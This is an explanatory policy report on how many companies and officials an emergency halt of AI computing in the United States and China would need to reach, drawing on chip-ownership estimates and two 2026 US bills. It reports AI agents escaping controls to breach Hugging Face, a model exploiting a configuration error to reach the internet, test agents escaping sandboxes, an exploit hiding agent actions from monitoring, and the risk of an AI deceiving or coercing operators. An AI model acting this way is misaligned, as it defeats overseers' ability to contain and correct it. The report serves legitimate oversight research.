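# How many actors an emergency compute halt must reach in China and the United States

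## What an emergency compute halt is and how its actors are counted

An emergency compute halt is an urgent, temporary stop to some or all AI workloads on a country's large computing clusters. A government orders it, or companies agree to it, because an AI system is out of control. However capable an AI system is, it runs on chips, and it stops when every chip running a copy of it stops. Somebody has to switch those chips off, whether an executive at a cloud company, the operator of a data center, the developer of the model, or an official with the power to compel them. A government that wanted a halt within hours or days would need to know who these people are in the United States and China, and how many there are.

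Research on halting AI has mostly dealt with measures slower than an emergency halt. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, write mainly about halts that governments prepare in advance and treat emergency halts separately. They judge that shutting down an AI system is fairly simple while it runs in data centers, but they are unsure whether anyone could do so once copies have spread across personal computers. Halting large clusters would therefore address only systems that are still in data centers.

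That case became less hypothetical in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and wants shutdown procedures that run without a human. It also reported that shutdown is difficult because strong AI systems run across many machines, and nobody can switch them off from a single point.

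### Three kinds of halt

In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the popular term "kill switch" covers actions ranging from shutting down one building to shutting down the internet. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND thinks shutting down one building could be trivially easy. Three kinds of halt fall between these extremes, and they require different numbers of people.

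A model halt stops one AI model wherever it runs and leaves everything else on. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, proposes this kind of halt. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company that operates a model and offers it to others to stop inference (running the trained model), cut off users' access or shut the model down. The order would go to one company, so in principle a model halt needs only one actor. According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026.

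In practice a halt may need to reach more actors. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, point out that copies may already be running on infrastructure the developer does not control. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data center. The license gives the developer no operational control over the resulting agent, so calling the developer would not stop it. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor interviewed by USA Today, adds that an agent is a model plus a small program around it, the harness, which can switch to another company's model if it loses the first.

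A frontier halt turns off every cluster large enough to train or run the most capable models, whatever is running there, so nobody has to work out first which cluster holds the rogue system. The closest legal power is in *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a British cyber security bill, which would let a minister direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency. In September 2026, the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). A frontier halt could miss a rogue system running on a smaller cluster. Serving a model takes far less compute than training it, Colgan and colleagues note, so the system could run at many sites that are too small to have trained it and harder for a government to spot.

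A near-total halt closes that gap by reaching nearly all AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is meant for lasting control rather than an emergency, but it shows how low a threshold can be set. Its rules begin at clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while a common threshold for a frontier-scale cluster is 100,000, which is 6,250 times as high.

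### Clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI cluster is a set of AI chips with connections fast enough for them to work on one job together. AI chips multiply matrices quickly and have high-bandwidth memory nearby. The boundary between clusters is partly a matter of convention. Under the draft treaty, chips belong to one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their operators have networked them to perform workloads together.

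Since clusters contain different chips, analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI, a research organization whose data underlie most counts of chip owners, uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot calculate at 8-bit precision, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate. Epoch estimates that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100e and 824 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. At that ratio, a cluster at the frontier-scale threshold of 100,000 H100e draws roughly 80 megawatts. Abilene has about ten times the threshold's computing capacity.

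A chip's peak operations are the maximum on its specification sheet, and real workloads often fall well short of it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the count of operations "only half the story", because a chip must also move data between its memory and its calculating units. A chip that calculates faster than its memory can supply data sits idle part of the time. Epoch has since built an index that includes memory and communication between chips, and it gives a much higher growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

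The choice of unit affects each owner's share because owners hold different mixes of chips. The gap between the two growth rates suggests that a company with mostly new chips holds more of the capacity a runaway agent could use than its share of H100e indicates. This could change the ranking of owners of similar size, but it is unlikely to turn a small owner into a large one.

### The parties at a data center

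Several companies can play different roles in one cluster. According to Epoch AI's records, Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, OpenAI uses them, and American Electric Power is the energy company. A chip owner controls the AI chips. A landlord owns or runs the building and its power supply, and doesn't have to own any chips. A tenant runs its workloads on chips that another company owns. A developer trains and deploys frontier models, so OpenAI is both a tenant and a developer at Abilene. The power supplier is usually a utility. One company may fill most of these roles. Google, for example, owns chips, develops models on some of them, and rents others to customers.

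Each party can halt compute in a different way. A developer can stop its own model at every site where it still controls the software. A chip owner can cut off a tenant or power down the machines, which stops every model on them. A landlord can cut a building's electricity and network. The power supplier has the least effective means, because data centers have generators and batteries. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough.

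A party is an independent decision-maker if it can stop a workload, or refuse to, without another party's consent. An outside investor in a campus who has no say over its operation does not count, nor does a subsidiary that must ask its parent company. A utility is a doubtful case, since the workload continues on backup power after the utility cuts the supply. A company with two roles at the same site counts once.

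The parties at a single site are substitutes for one another. If Oracle powers down a hall of chips, nobody needs to call the landlord, who matters only if Oracle refuses or does not answer. Switching off one campus, however, does not stop work at any other. The number of actors a halt must reach is therefore the size of the smallest group that includes, for every workload to be stopped, at least one actor who controls it. Adding landlords to a list of chip owners adds actors who could help, but does not necessarily raise the number who must be reached.

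That minimum assumes cooperation. Colgan and colleagues warn that an operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and that a capable AI system could cause this by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people in charge. A company counted as one actor may also need a chief executive, a duty engineer and a lawyer to agree to the halt, possibly in the middle of the night.

Public records cover some of these parties much better than others. Of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's data center database, 86 have a named chip owner, 71 a named user and 19 a named energy company. The database has no field for the landlord. Epoch acknowledges that the satellite images it relies on in part can leave both owner and user unclear. Outsiders can count chip owners best, which is a reason to start with them but doesn't show that they are the right party to call.

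### The coverage count

Suppose, then, that each chip has one owner and that a government calls the largest owners first. The coverage count is the number of calls it needs to reach a given share of the compute. Rank the owners by share, so that s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ and so on. N(x) is the smallest n for which

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ x

In a made-up country, three companies own 50, 30 and 20 percent of the compute. The two largest together hold 80 percent, so N(80%) = 2. To reach 90 percent, the government must also call the third company, so N(90%) = 3.

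If ten small companies with 2 percent each replace the third company, N(80%) is still 2. But N(90%) rises to 7, because it takes five of the small companies to supply the missing 10 percentage points, and N(99%) rises to 12, which is every company. The two largest owners are unchanged, and the small companies affect the count only when the target is above 80 percent. Two analysts with the same data can therefore report 2 actors or 12, depending on how much compute they are willing to leave running.

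Near a threshold, a small error in estimated ownership can change the count. If the second company actually owns 29 percent and the third 21, N(80%) rises from 2 to 3, and ownership estimates are rarely accurate to one percentage point. The count is also a lower bound, because it holds only if every owner complies. If the company with 50 percent refuses, half the compute keeps running even if all the others are reached.

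Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world's AI compute to "Other" owners, who include dozens of smaller cloud companies, so treating that category as one company would make the count too low. For joint ventures, Epoch informally assigns chips to the company that controls them, even where a data center developer or outside investors own part of the cluster. This rule is more useful for a halt, which depends on who controls the chips, but it can leave out a partner whose consent the named owner needs.

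### Located, owned and used

"Chinese compute" can mean chips located in China, owned by Chinese companies, or used by Chinese companies, and "American compute" is ambiguous in the same way. Most of the data that name companies record ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them or where they are. When a cloud company rents chips to a developer, Epoch counts them as the cloud company's. American cloud companies fairly often build data centers abroad, so their totals include chips outside the United States. Most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China.

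Estimates by location give each country's share of computing power but do not divide it among companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Epoch later estimated from customs records, on its AI chips page, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. These figures show where a halt would have to take effect, but a coverage count requires each owner's share.

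If an American company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents its chips to a Chinese developer, an order from Beijing to switch off every AI chip in China would not cover those chips. Beijing could tell the developer to stop its workload, but only the American owner, the landlord or the Malaysian authorities could turn off the machines. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access of this kind supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. That share may fall if Washington enforces its rule of 16 November, which requires a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute.

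Smuggled chips create the opposite problem, because they are in China but Epoch's standard "China" category excludes them. That category also combines all mainland Chinese buyers, whether or not the state owns them, so it cannot show how many companies a halt in China would involve.

### Four points of disagreement

The most basic dispute is over whom to count. A handful of large American companies own most of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the compute they use but can still stop their own models. Smaller cloud companies and data center landlords also count if the large owners' cooperation is not enough.

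The value of x in N(x) depends on how much compute may keep running. A government that can tolerate a fifth of the chips staying on must contact far fewer actors than one that fears even a single surviving copy of an AI model.

The count for China depends on whether its companies would all act together on an order from Beijing or someone would have to reach each of them separately.

The last disagreement is about how the number of actors will change. New owners are entering the market and the largest ones are still buying, so the number could rise or fall before any government has to order a halt.

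## The view that a few large American companies are enough

A few American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a government might have to call only a handful of executives to halt most AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71 percent of the AI compute it tracks worldwide at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An owner can stop whatever runs on its chips, so the government could act without first working out who was using them.

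The next two owners are much smaller. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 852,000 H100e. SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI and now part of SpaceX, had about 554,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. CoreWeave therefore adds about 4 percentage points to the hyperscalers' 71 percent, and SpaceXAI adds about 3, for a combined share of roughly 78 percent across the seven owners.

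### The seven largest owners

The figures below for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported Epoch's estimates without intervals. The last column is calculated from these figures, scaled so that the five hyperscalers add up to Epoch's 71 percent.

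| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% interval | Running share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | not given | 42% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | not given | 55% |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million | 66% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | not given | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 | 75% |
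| SpaceXAI | 554,000 | 554,000–714,000 | 78% |

Network World's figures are second-hand, and the article attributes about half of Amazon's compute to AMD, although Epoch knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon. The totals are consistent, however. The five hyperscalers' figures add up to 14.3 million H100e, about 71 percent of 20 million.

The wide intervals overstate the uncertainty about shares because, as Epoch points out, some of the error is common to all owners. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch estimates, every large customer probably has more of them, and the shares barely change.

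Three calls would reach more than half the world's AI compute. The seventh would add less than 3 percentage points, and further calls would add even less. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave has an interest in that claim, but Epoch also found no other neocloud close to it in size. If the estimate is right, each of those 15 calls would add less than 0.3 points on average. Tesla, which is not a cloud company, reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, or about 0.6 percent of the world total.

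The seven also own most of the chips that the leading developers use. Google, Meta and SpaceX have their own AI labs, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, mainly from others among the seven. A rogue system from one of these labs would probably start on hardware owned by one of the seven.

### How Epoch estimates who owns the chips

There is no public register of chip owners, so Epoch first estimates how many chips each manufacturer sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. Nvidia accounts for over 13 million of the 20 million H100e, so most of the work goes into dividing Nvidia's sales.

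Nvidia told investors that hyperscalers made up slightly over 50 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, and its finance chief explained that this meant its top five customers. In earlier quarters Nvidia gave a similar figure for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch takes to mean the same companies without Meta. These figures limit how much the group can have bought in total, but they don't show how much each company bought.

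Epoch uses figures from financial and industry analysts to divide Nvidia's sales among these companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Google's parent, Alphabet. Omdia, a market research firm, counted chips bought in 2024 and found similar proportions, with 485,000 for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta. Some of Nvidia's revenue comes from products such as gaming cards, which Epoch assumes these companies do not buy. Epoch therefore divides the percentages by 0.88, the data center business's share of Nvidia's revenue, which gives Microsoft about 21 percent of data center sales.

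Epoch then checks the result against capital spending, a check that works best for Microsoft and Meta because they rely mainly on Nvidia. If Meta had kept the 11 percent share that analysts gave it for 2024, Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025. That is unlikely, since AI was driving the spending up that year, so Epoch raised Meta's share to about 13 percent.

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

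(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half and d between 5 and 10 percent, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Epoch multiplies the hyperscalers' chip counts by this factor. It then runs the whole model many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

Chips that a cloud company designs for itself are easier to assign to an owner. Epoch counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's. It estimates the number of TPUs from what Broadcom, Google's design partner, tells investors about its revenue and from an estimated price per chip. Amazon has disclosed its Trainium2 volumes. Epoch's estimate for Google is about 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. The data leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch considers far less numerous, so both companies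 own slightly more than the table shows.

CoreWeave's chip count requires a different method because the company's filings gave chip counts only up to the end of 2024. At that point it had 250,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells) and 360 megawatts of power. During 2024 it had added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU including surrounding equipment. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts by December. To estimate how many chips it added that year, Epoch assumed that it bought the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and divided each quarter's new megawatts by the power those chips need. Newer chips need more power, about 2,080 watts for a B200.

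Epoch estimates that CoreWeave has 781,000 H100e in operation, or 852,000 including chips still waiting for power. Two checks support the estimate. At typical rental prices, the fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Applying the compute per megawatt at the Abilene campus to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts gives 734,000 H100e, 6 percent below Epoch's figure for chips in operation.

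For SpaceXAI, Epoch counts the chips running at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, the company's two data centers near Memphis, Tennessee. The company has stated most of these numbers. The interval extends only above the estimate because Epoch thinks there is a one-in-three chance that part of the next group of chips was already running by the end of December.

### Where the estimates are weakest

Oracle is the hardest of the five hyperscalers to measure. Omdia's figure for 2024 is the only analyst estimate of its purchases that Epoch found. For 2025, Epoch compared Oracle's capital spending of $35 billion with Meta's $72 billion. It then adjusted Oracle's share upward, to 7 or 8 percent of Nvidia's AI chips, because Oracle leases its data centers and spends most of its budget on equipment. At that share, about half of the chips Oracle bought in the first three quarters of 2025 would have gone to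 Abilene, its largest project, which is plausible but only weak evidence for the estimate.

The split between Amazon and Google is also uncertain. Epoch estimates that each accounted for about 9 percent of Nvidia's data center sales in 2025. Both were expanding their own chip programs that year, so they may have bought less. Epoch thinks it can mostly rule out a share of 5 percent or less for either company, partly because the press reported that each had ordered at least $10 billion worth of Nvidia's newest server racks.

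Neither problem affects the number of calls much. Nvidia's statements constrain the hyperscalers' combined purchases more tightly than any one company's share, so if Epoch's estimate for Oracle or Google is too high, its estimate for another company on the list is probably too low. The order of the calls might change, but a government calling all five would reach about the same amount of compute. The number of calls needed to reach half the world's compute is also fairly certain. Google and Microsoft together have less than half even at the top of Google's interval, and with Amazon they have more than half even at the bottom.

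Errors in the world total matter more, because they change every share at once. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had double-counted about 1 million H100e of Oracle's chips by also including them under "Other" owners. Without the correction, the hyperscalers' share would be about 68 percent instead of 71. An error of that size could determine whether a government appears to need five calls or six to reach 70 percent.

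The rule that assigns in-house chips to their designer no longer always holds. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs through Broadcom, and Epoch expects about a gigawatt of them in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e per chip, that is about 1.4 million H100e, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. SpaceX had also grown to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, according to Epoch. The bottom of the table has therefore probably changed since the fourth quarter of 2025, the latest quarter for which Epoch gives the hyperscalers' combined share.

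The unit used to measure compute affects Google's share most, because three quarters of its compute is in TPUs. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's index of capacity for running agents, says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for about 73 percent of that capacity in mid-2026 but only 50 percent of peak operations. Google may therefore hold less than a quarter of the compute that matters most for a runaway agent.

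### From the world total to the United States

All these shares are of the world's compute, but a US halt concerns chips in the United States. The minimum shares of US compute can be calculated from Epoch's figure of 72 percent for the American share of AI compute.

Other owners hold about 22 percent of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5 of those 22 percentage points to Chinese customers, whose chips are probably mostly in China. If all the remaining 17 points were in the United States, the seven companies would still own 55 of the country's 72 points, or about 76 percent.

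Some of the compute in those 17 points is actually abroad. Nvidia attributed 15 percent of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", its name for projects that build up other countries' computing capacity, and said the main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The seven companies' share of American compute is therefore probably higher than 76 percent. That minimum is rough because the two estimates cover different periods and use different data, but the argument that a few calls would be enough does not depend on confusing shares of world compute with shares of American compute.

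The same executives could presumably also shut off the chips in their companies' foreign data centers, which would help if the rogue system had spread there.

A halt also has to reach only the chips that are running. Epoch estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, because installation takes weeks or months. About 69 percent of Google's chips were running, 74 percent of Meta's and 92 percent of CoreWeave's. CoreWeave's share of running chips was therefore somewhat larger than its share in the table.

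### Stopping a fleet that does many jobs

It is harder to say whether an owner would, or should, switch off all its chips. Google's chips do many unrelated jobs. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch roughly estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, used 46 percent of the running fleet, with an interval of 32 to 67 percent. That share includes the part of Google Cloud that serves DeepMind's models to businesses. The rest went to outside cloud customers and to Google's own products, including search, advertising, translation and maps.

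Meta has a simpler version of the same problem. Epoch attributes about half of Meta's running chips to its AI lab and most of the rest to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

Stopping such a fleet could be very expensive. Meta's advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, or about $550 million a day. Meta could still show advertisements without its recommender systems, so it would not lose all of this revenue. But losing a tenth of it for three days would cost about $165 million, not counting any harm to advertisers.

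The loss is easier to calculate for an owner that rents out its chips. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, Google and the AI startup Reflection AI are together worth $2.32 billion a month, or about $76 million a day. SpaceX could lose that much each day of a halt if the contracts excuse customers from paying while the machines are off.

An owner under an order to "stop AI" would therefore have to choose which work to stop, and would have good reason to keep its most profitable systems running. Leaving on even a recommender system, which is not the target, could be dangerous because its chips might also be able to run a copy of the rogue system. If Google, which owns a quarter of the world's compute, stopped only DeepMind's share, perhaps half of Google's compute would stay on. That is around 1.8 million H100e, or 18 times the threshold for a frontier-scale cluster.

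Supporters of the short list can reply that owners could shut down some sites and keep the rest running, because some of the largest sites serve a single customer. Amazon built its Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Anthropic. Epoch estimates that the campus had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and gained around 200,000 more in the first half of 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has about 280,000. Amazon and SpaceX could switch off these two sites, with about 950,000 H100e between them, without affecting Amazon's shops or any other cloud customer, though doing so would still be expensive.

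Chip owners can also reach some copies of a model that its developer cannot. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on compute that may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, and Epoch notes that a developer may have no operational control over such capacity. To halt those copies, it would be better to call the chip owner than the developer.

The seven companies are also one another's customers, which provides some backup if one of them doesn't respond. Epoch infers from CoreWeave's filings that 72 percent of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue came from Microsoft, so Microsoft could stop much of the work on CoreWeave's chips by shutting down what it runs there. Google's own fleet has no comparable backup. If Google refused, or if its lawyers questioned the order for a day, the other six companies could stop only about 53 percent of the world's compute.

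Selective stopping also requires the owner to know where the rogue system is. This is easy at a site with one customer, but many sites are shared, and outsiders often cannot tell which ones. Amazon has another large data center in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e. At least one analyst attributes it to Anthropic, but Epoch is less sure that Anthropic is the only user. Amazon knows who rents each machine, but it may not know which model a customer's software is running. If it doesn't, it can only cut off the whole customer or leave the system on.

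## The view that the AI developers are the ones to reach

Another view is that a government should call the AI developers first. A developer knows which model is running, at least for the copies it runs itself, while a cloud company may not know which model a customer is running on its machines. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 rest largely on this view.

Developers control their models because they hold the weights and the credentials. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can run the model without a copy of them. The credentials are the keys and passwords that let customers reach the model and AI agents log in to other machines. To stop a model, a developer ends the jobs that run it, closes the interface that customers use and cancels the credentials. Some companies already sell tools for this last step. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for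 example, has a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, it can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account and then block the credentials the agent needs.

One developer's decision can stop work on chips that several companies own. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic also signed agreements with CoreWeave and SpaceX in spring 2026. Anthropic could stop its models alone, but a government working through the chip owners would need all four companies to act, and each would have to separate the machines Anthropic uses from those of its other customers.

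### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI did something close to this in September 2026, when it paused training of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI didn't need the owners of the chips it rented to switch anything off, because the pause applied to its own jobs.

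The pause lasted 11 days, during which OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and barred internet access. It resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October and announced this three weeks later.

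The wording suggests that the pause covered OpenAI's internal use and that customers could keep using its released models. OpenAI had also contained the original incident, so the pause did not test whether a developer can stop a system that resists. The company alone decided when to restart. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that neither organization had verified the fixes.

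This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has also made some pauses close to automatic. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that staff who receive an alert must stop the training run or evaluation unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This procedure is fast enough for an emergency halt and requires no call from a government.

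However, one developer's pause does not commit the others. While OpenAI was tightening its controls in August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A government worried about several developers would have to persuade or order each of them to pause.

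### How much compute the developers use

The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for five leading developers, all American. The estimates cover research, training and inference. The last column is calculated using the roughly 20 million H100e that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100e in December 2025 | 90% interval | Running share of world stock |
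|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 23% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 28% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 31% |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or about 30 percent of the world's stock. The share would be 21 percent if all five estimates were at the bottom of their intervals and 44 percent if all were at the top, though errors that large in the same direction are unlikely. The five used between 38 and 51 percent of the 12 to 16 million H100e in operation, and Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably under half.

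Even if every chip they used were in the United States, the five developers would account for only about 43 percent of American compute, whereas the seven largest chip owners hold at least 76 percent. The rest of the world's compute probably goes to smaller developers, to people running openly released models, and to systems for advertising, biology or robotics. A halt through developers would leave these workloads running, which makes it much less disruptive than a halt through chip owners but gives a rogue system more places to run.

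The estimate for OpenAI is among the better supported because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later. Epoch converts this capacity into H100e by assuming a mix of chips. For Anthropic, the evidence includes an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's, which at equal prices would mean about 0.7 million H100e. Epoch suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because the figures depend on how their parent companies divide their chips.

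Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are also among the seven largest chip owners. A government that could already contact those seven would therefore need to add only OpenAI and Anthropic to reach all nine companies on the two lists.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and it would require companies to keep the technical ability to carry one out. The Secretary would give the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

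Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could act only after a "covered incident", which includes a loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. A company would have 15 days to report such an incident, so officials would need to hear about it some other way for a halt within hours.

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. To be covered, a company must offer such a system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic would easily qualify, and Google probably would, since it sells access to its Gemini models. It is unclear whether Meta would, because it earns its money from advertising and the bill does not explain how to divide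 revenue between a product and the AI inside it. The bill would not cover a laboratory that trained a frontier model but sold nothing, or one that offered its model only for noncommercial use.

These tests apply to any company that operates a system, even if another company developed it. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, could also receive an order if it earned enough from them. Stopping one model everywhere might therefore take several orders.

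The bill's list of actions a company must be able to stop does not include training. The bill also exempts incidents that occur during "red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing". This could have excluded the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the test, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". The draft text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain why the bill fits that case poorly.

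### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its section on emergencies, section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development (including training), deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident, such as an AI system evading its developer's control. The Secretary could act before any such incident occurred.

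The Secretary could act quickly by issuing a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and the Secretary could skip advance notice if the danger was too close to allow it. The order would lapse after at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, but no court could suspend the order before the Secretary made it final, except on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable.

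Section 8 applies to any company, whatever its revenue, that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The $100 million test in the other bill probably takes less compute to meet. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and performs 400 trillion operations a second, $100 million pays for about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s would complete in about two weeks.

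Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the bill as focused on the largest developers. That is true of its rules on outside assessment, which apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the bill's emergency power would also apply to a startup with no revenue.

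An order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knowingly helped the developer continue the suspended work. That could include a cloud company that kept serving the model after learning of the order. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model. But the section does not require developers to prepare a way to shut down their models, or say how officials would check that they had complied.

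One provision could weaken the other routes to a halt by making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a developer's use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule covers any action with that "purpose or effect", so read literally, it would bar officials from ordering Oracle to power down OpenAI's chips because of such a risk, except through section 8. It could also block orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, unless Congress amended that bill to refer to section 8.

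Fines alone may not secure compliance with either bill. The AI Kill Switch Act caps fines for defying an order at $20 million a day. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year in early 2026, or about $82 million a day. The FRONTIER Act caps fines at $10 million per violation per day, but people who willfully break an order could also face up to ten years in prison, which may matter more to an executive deciding whether to comply.

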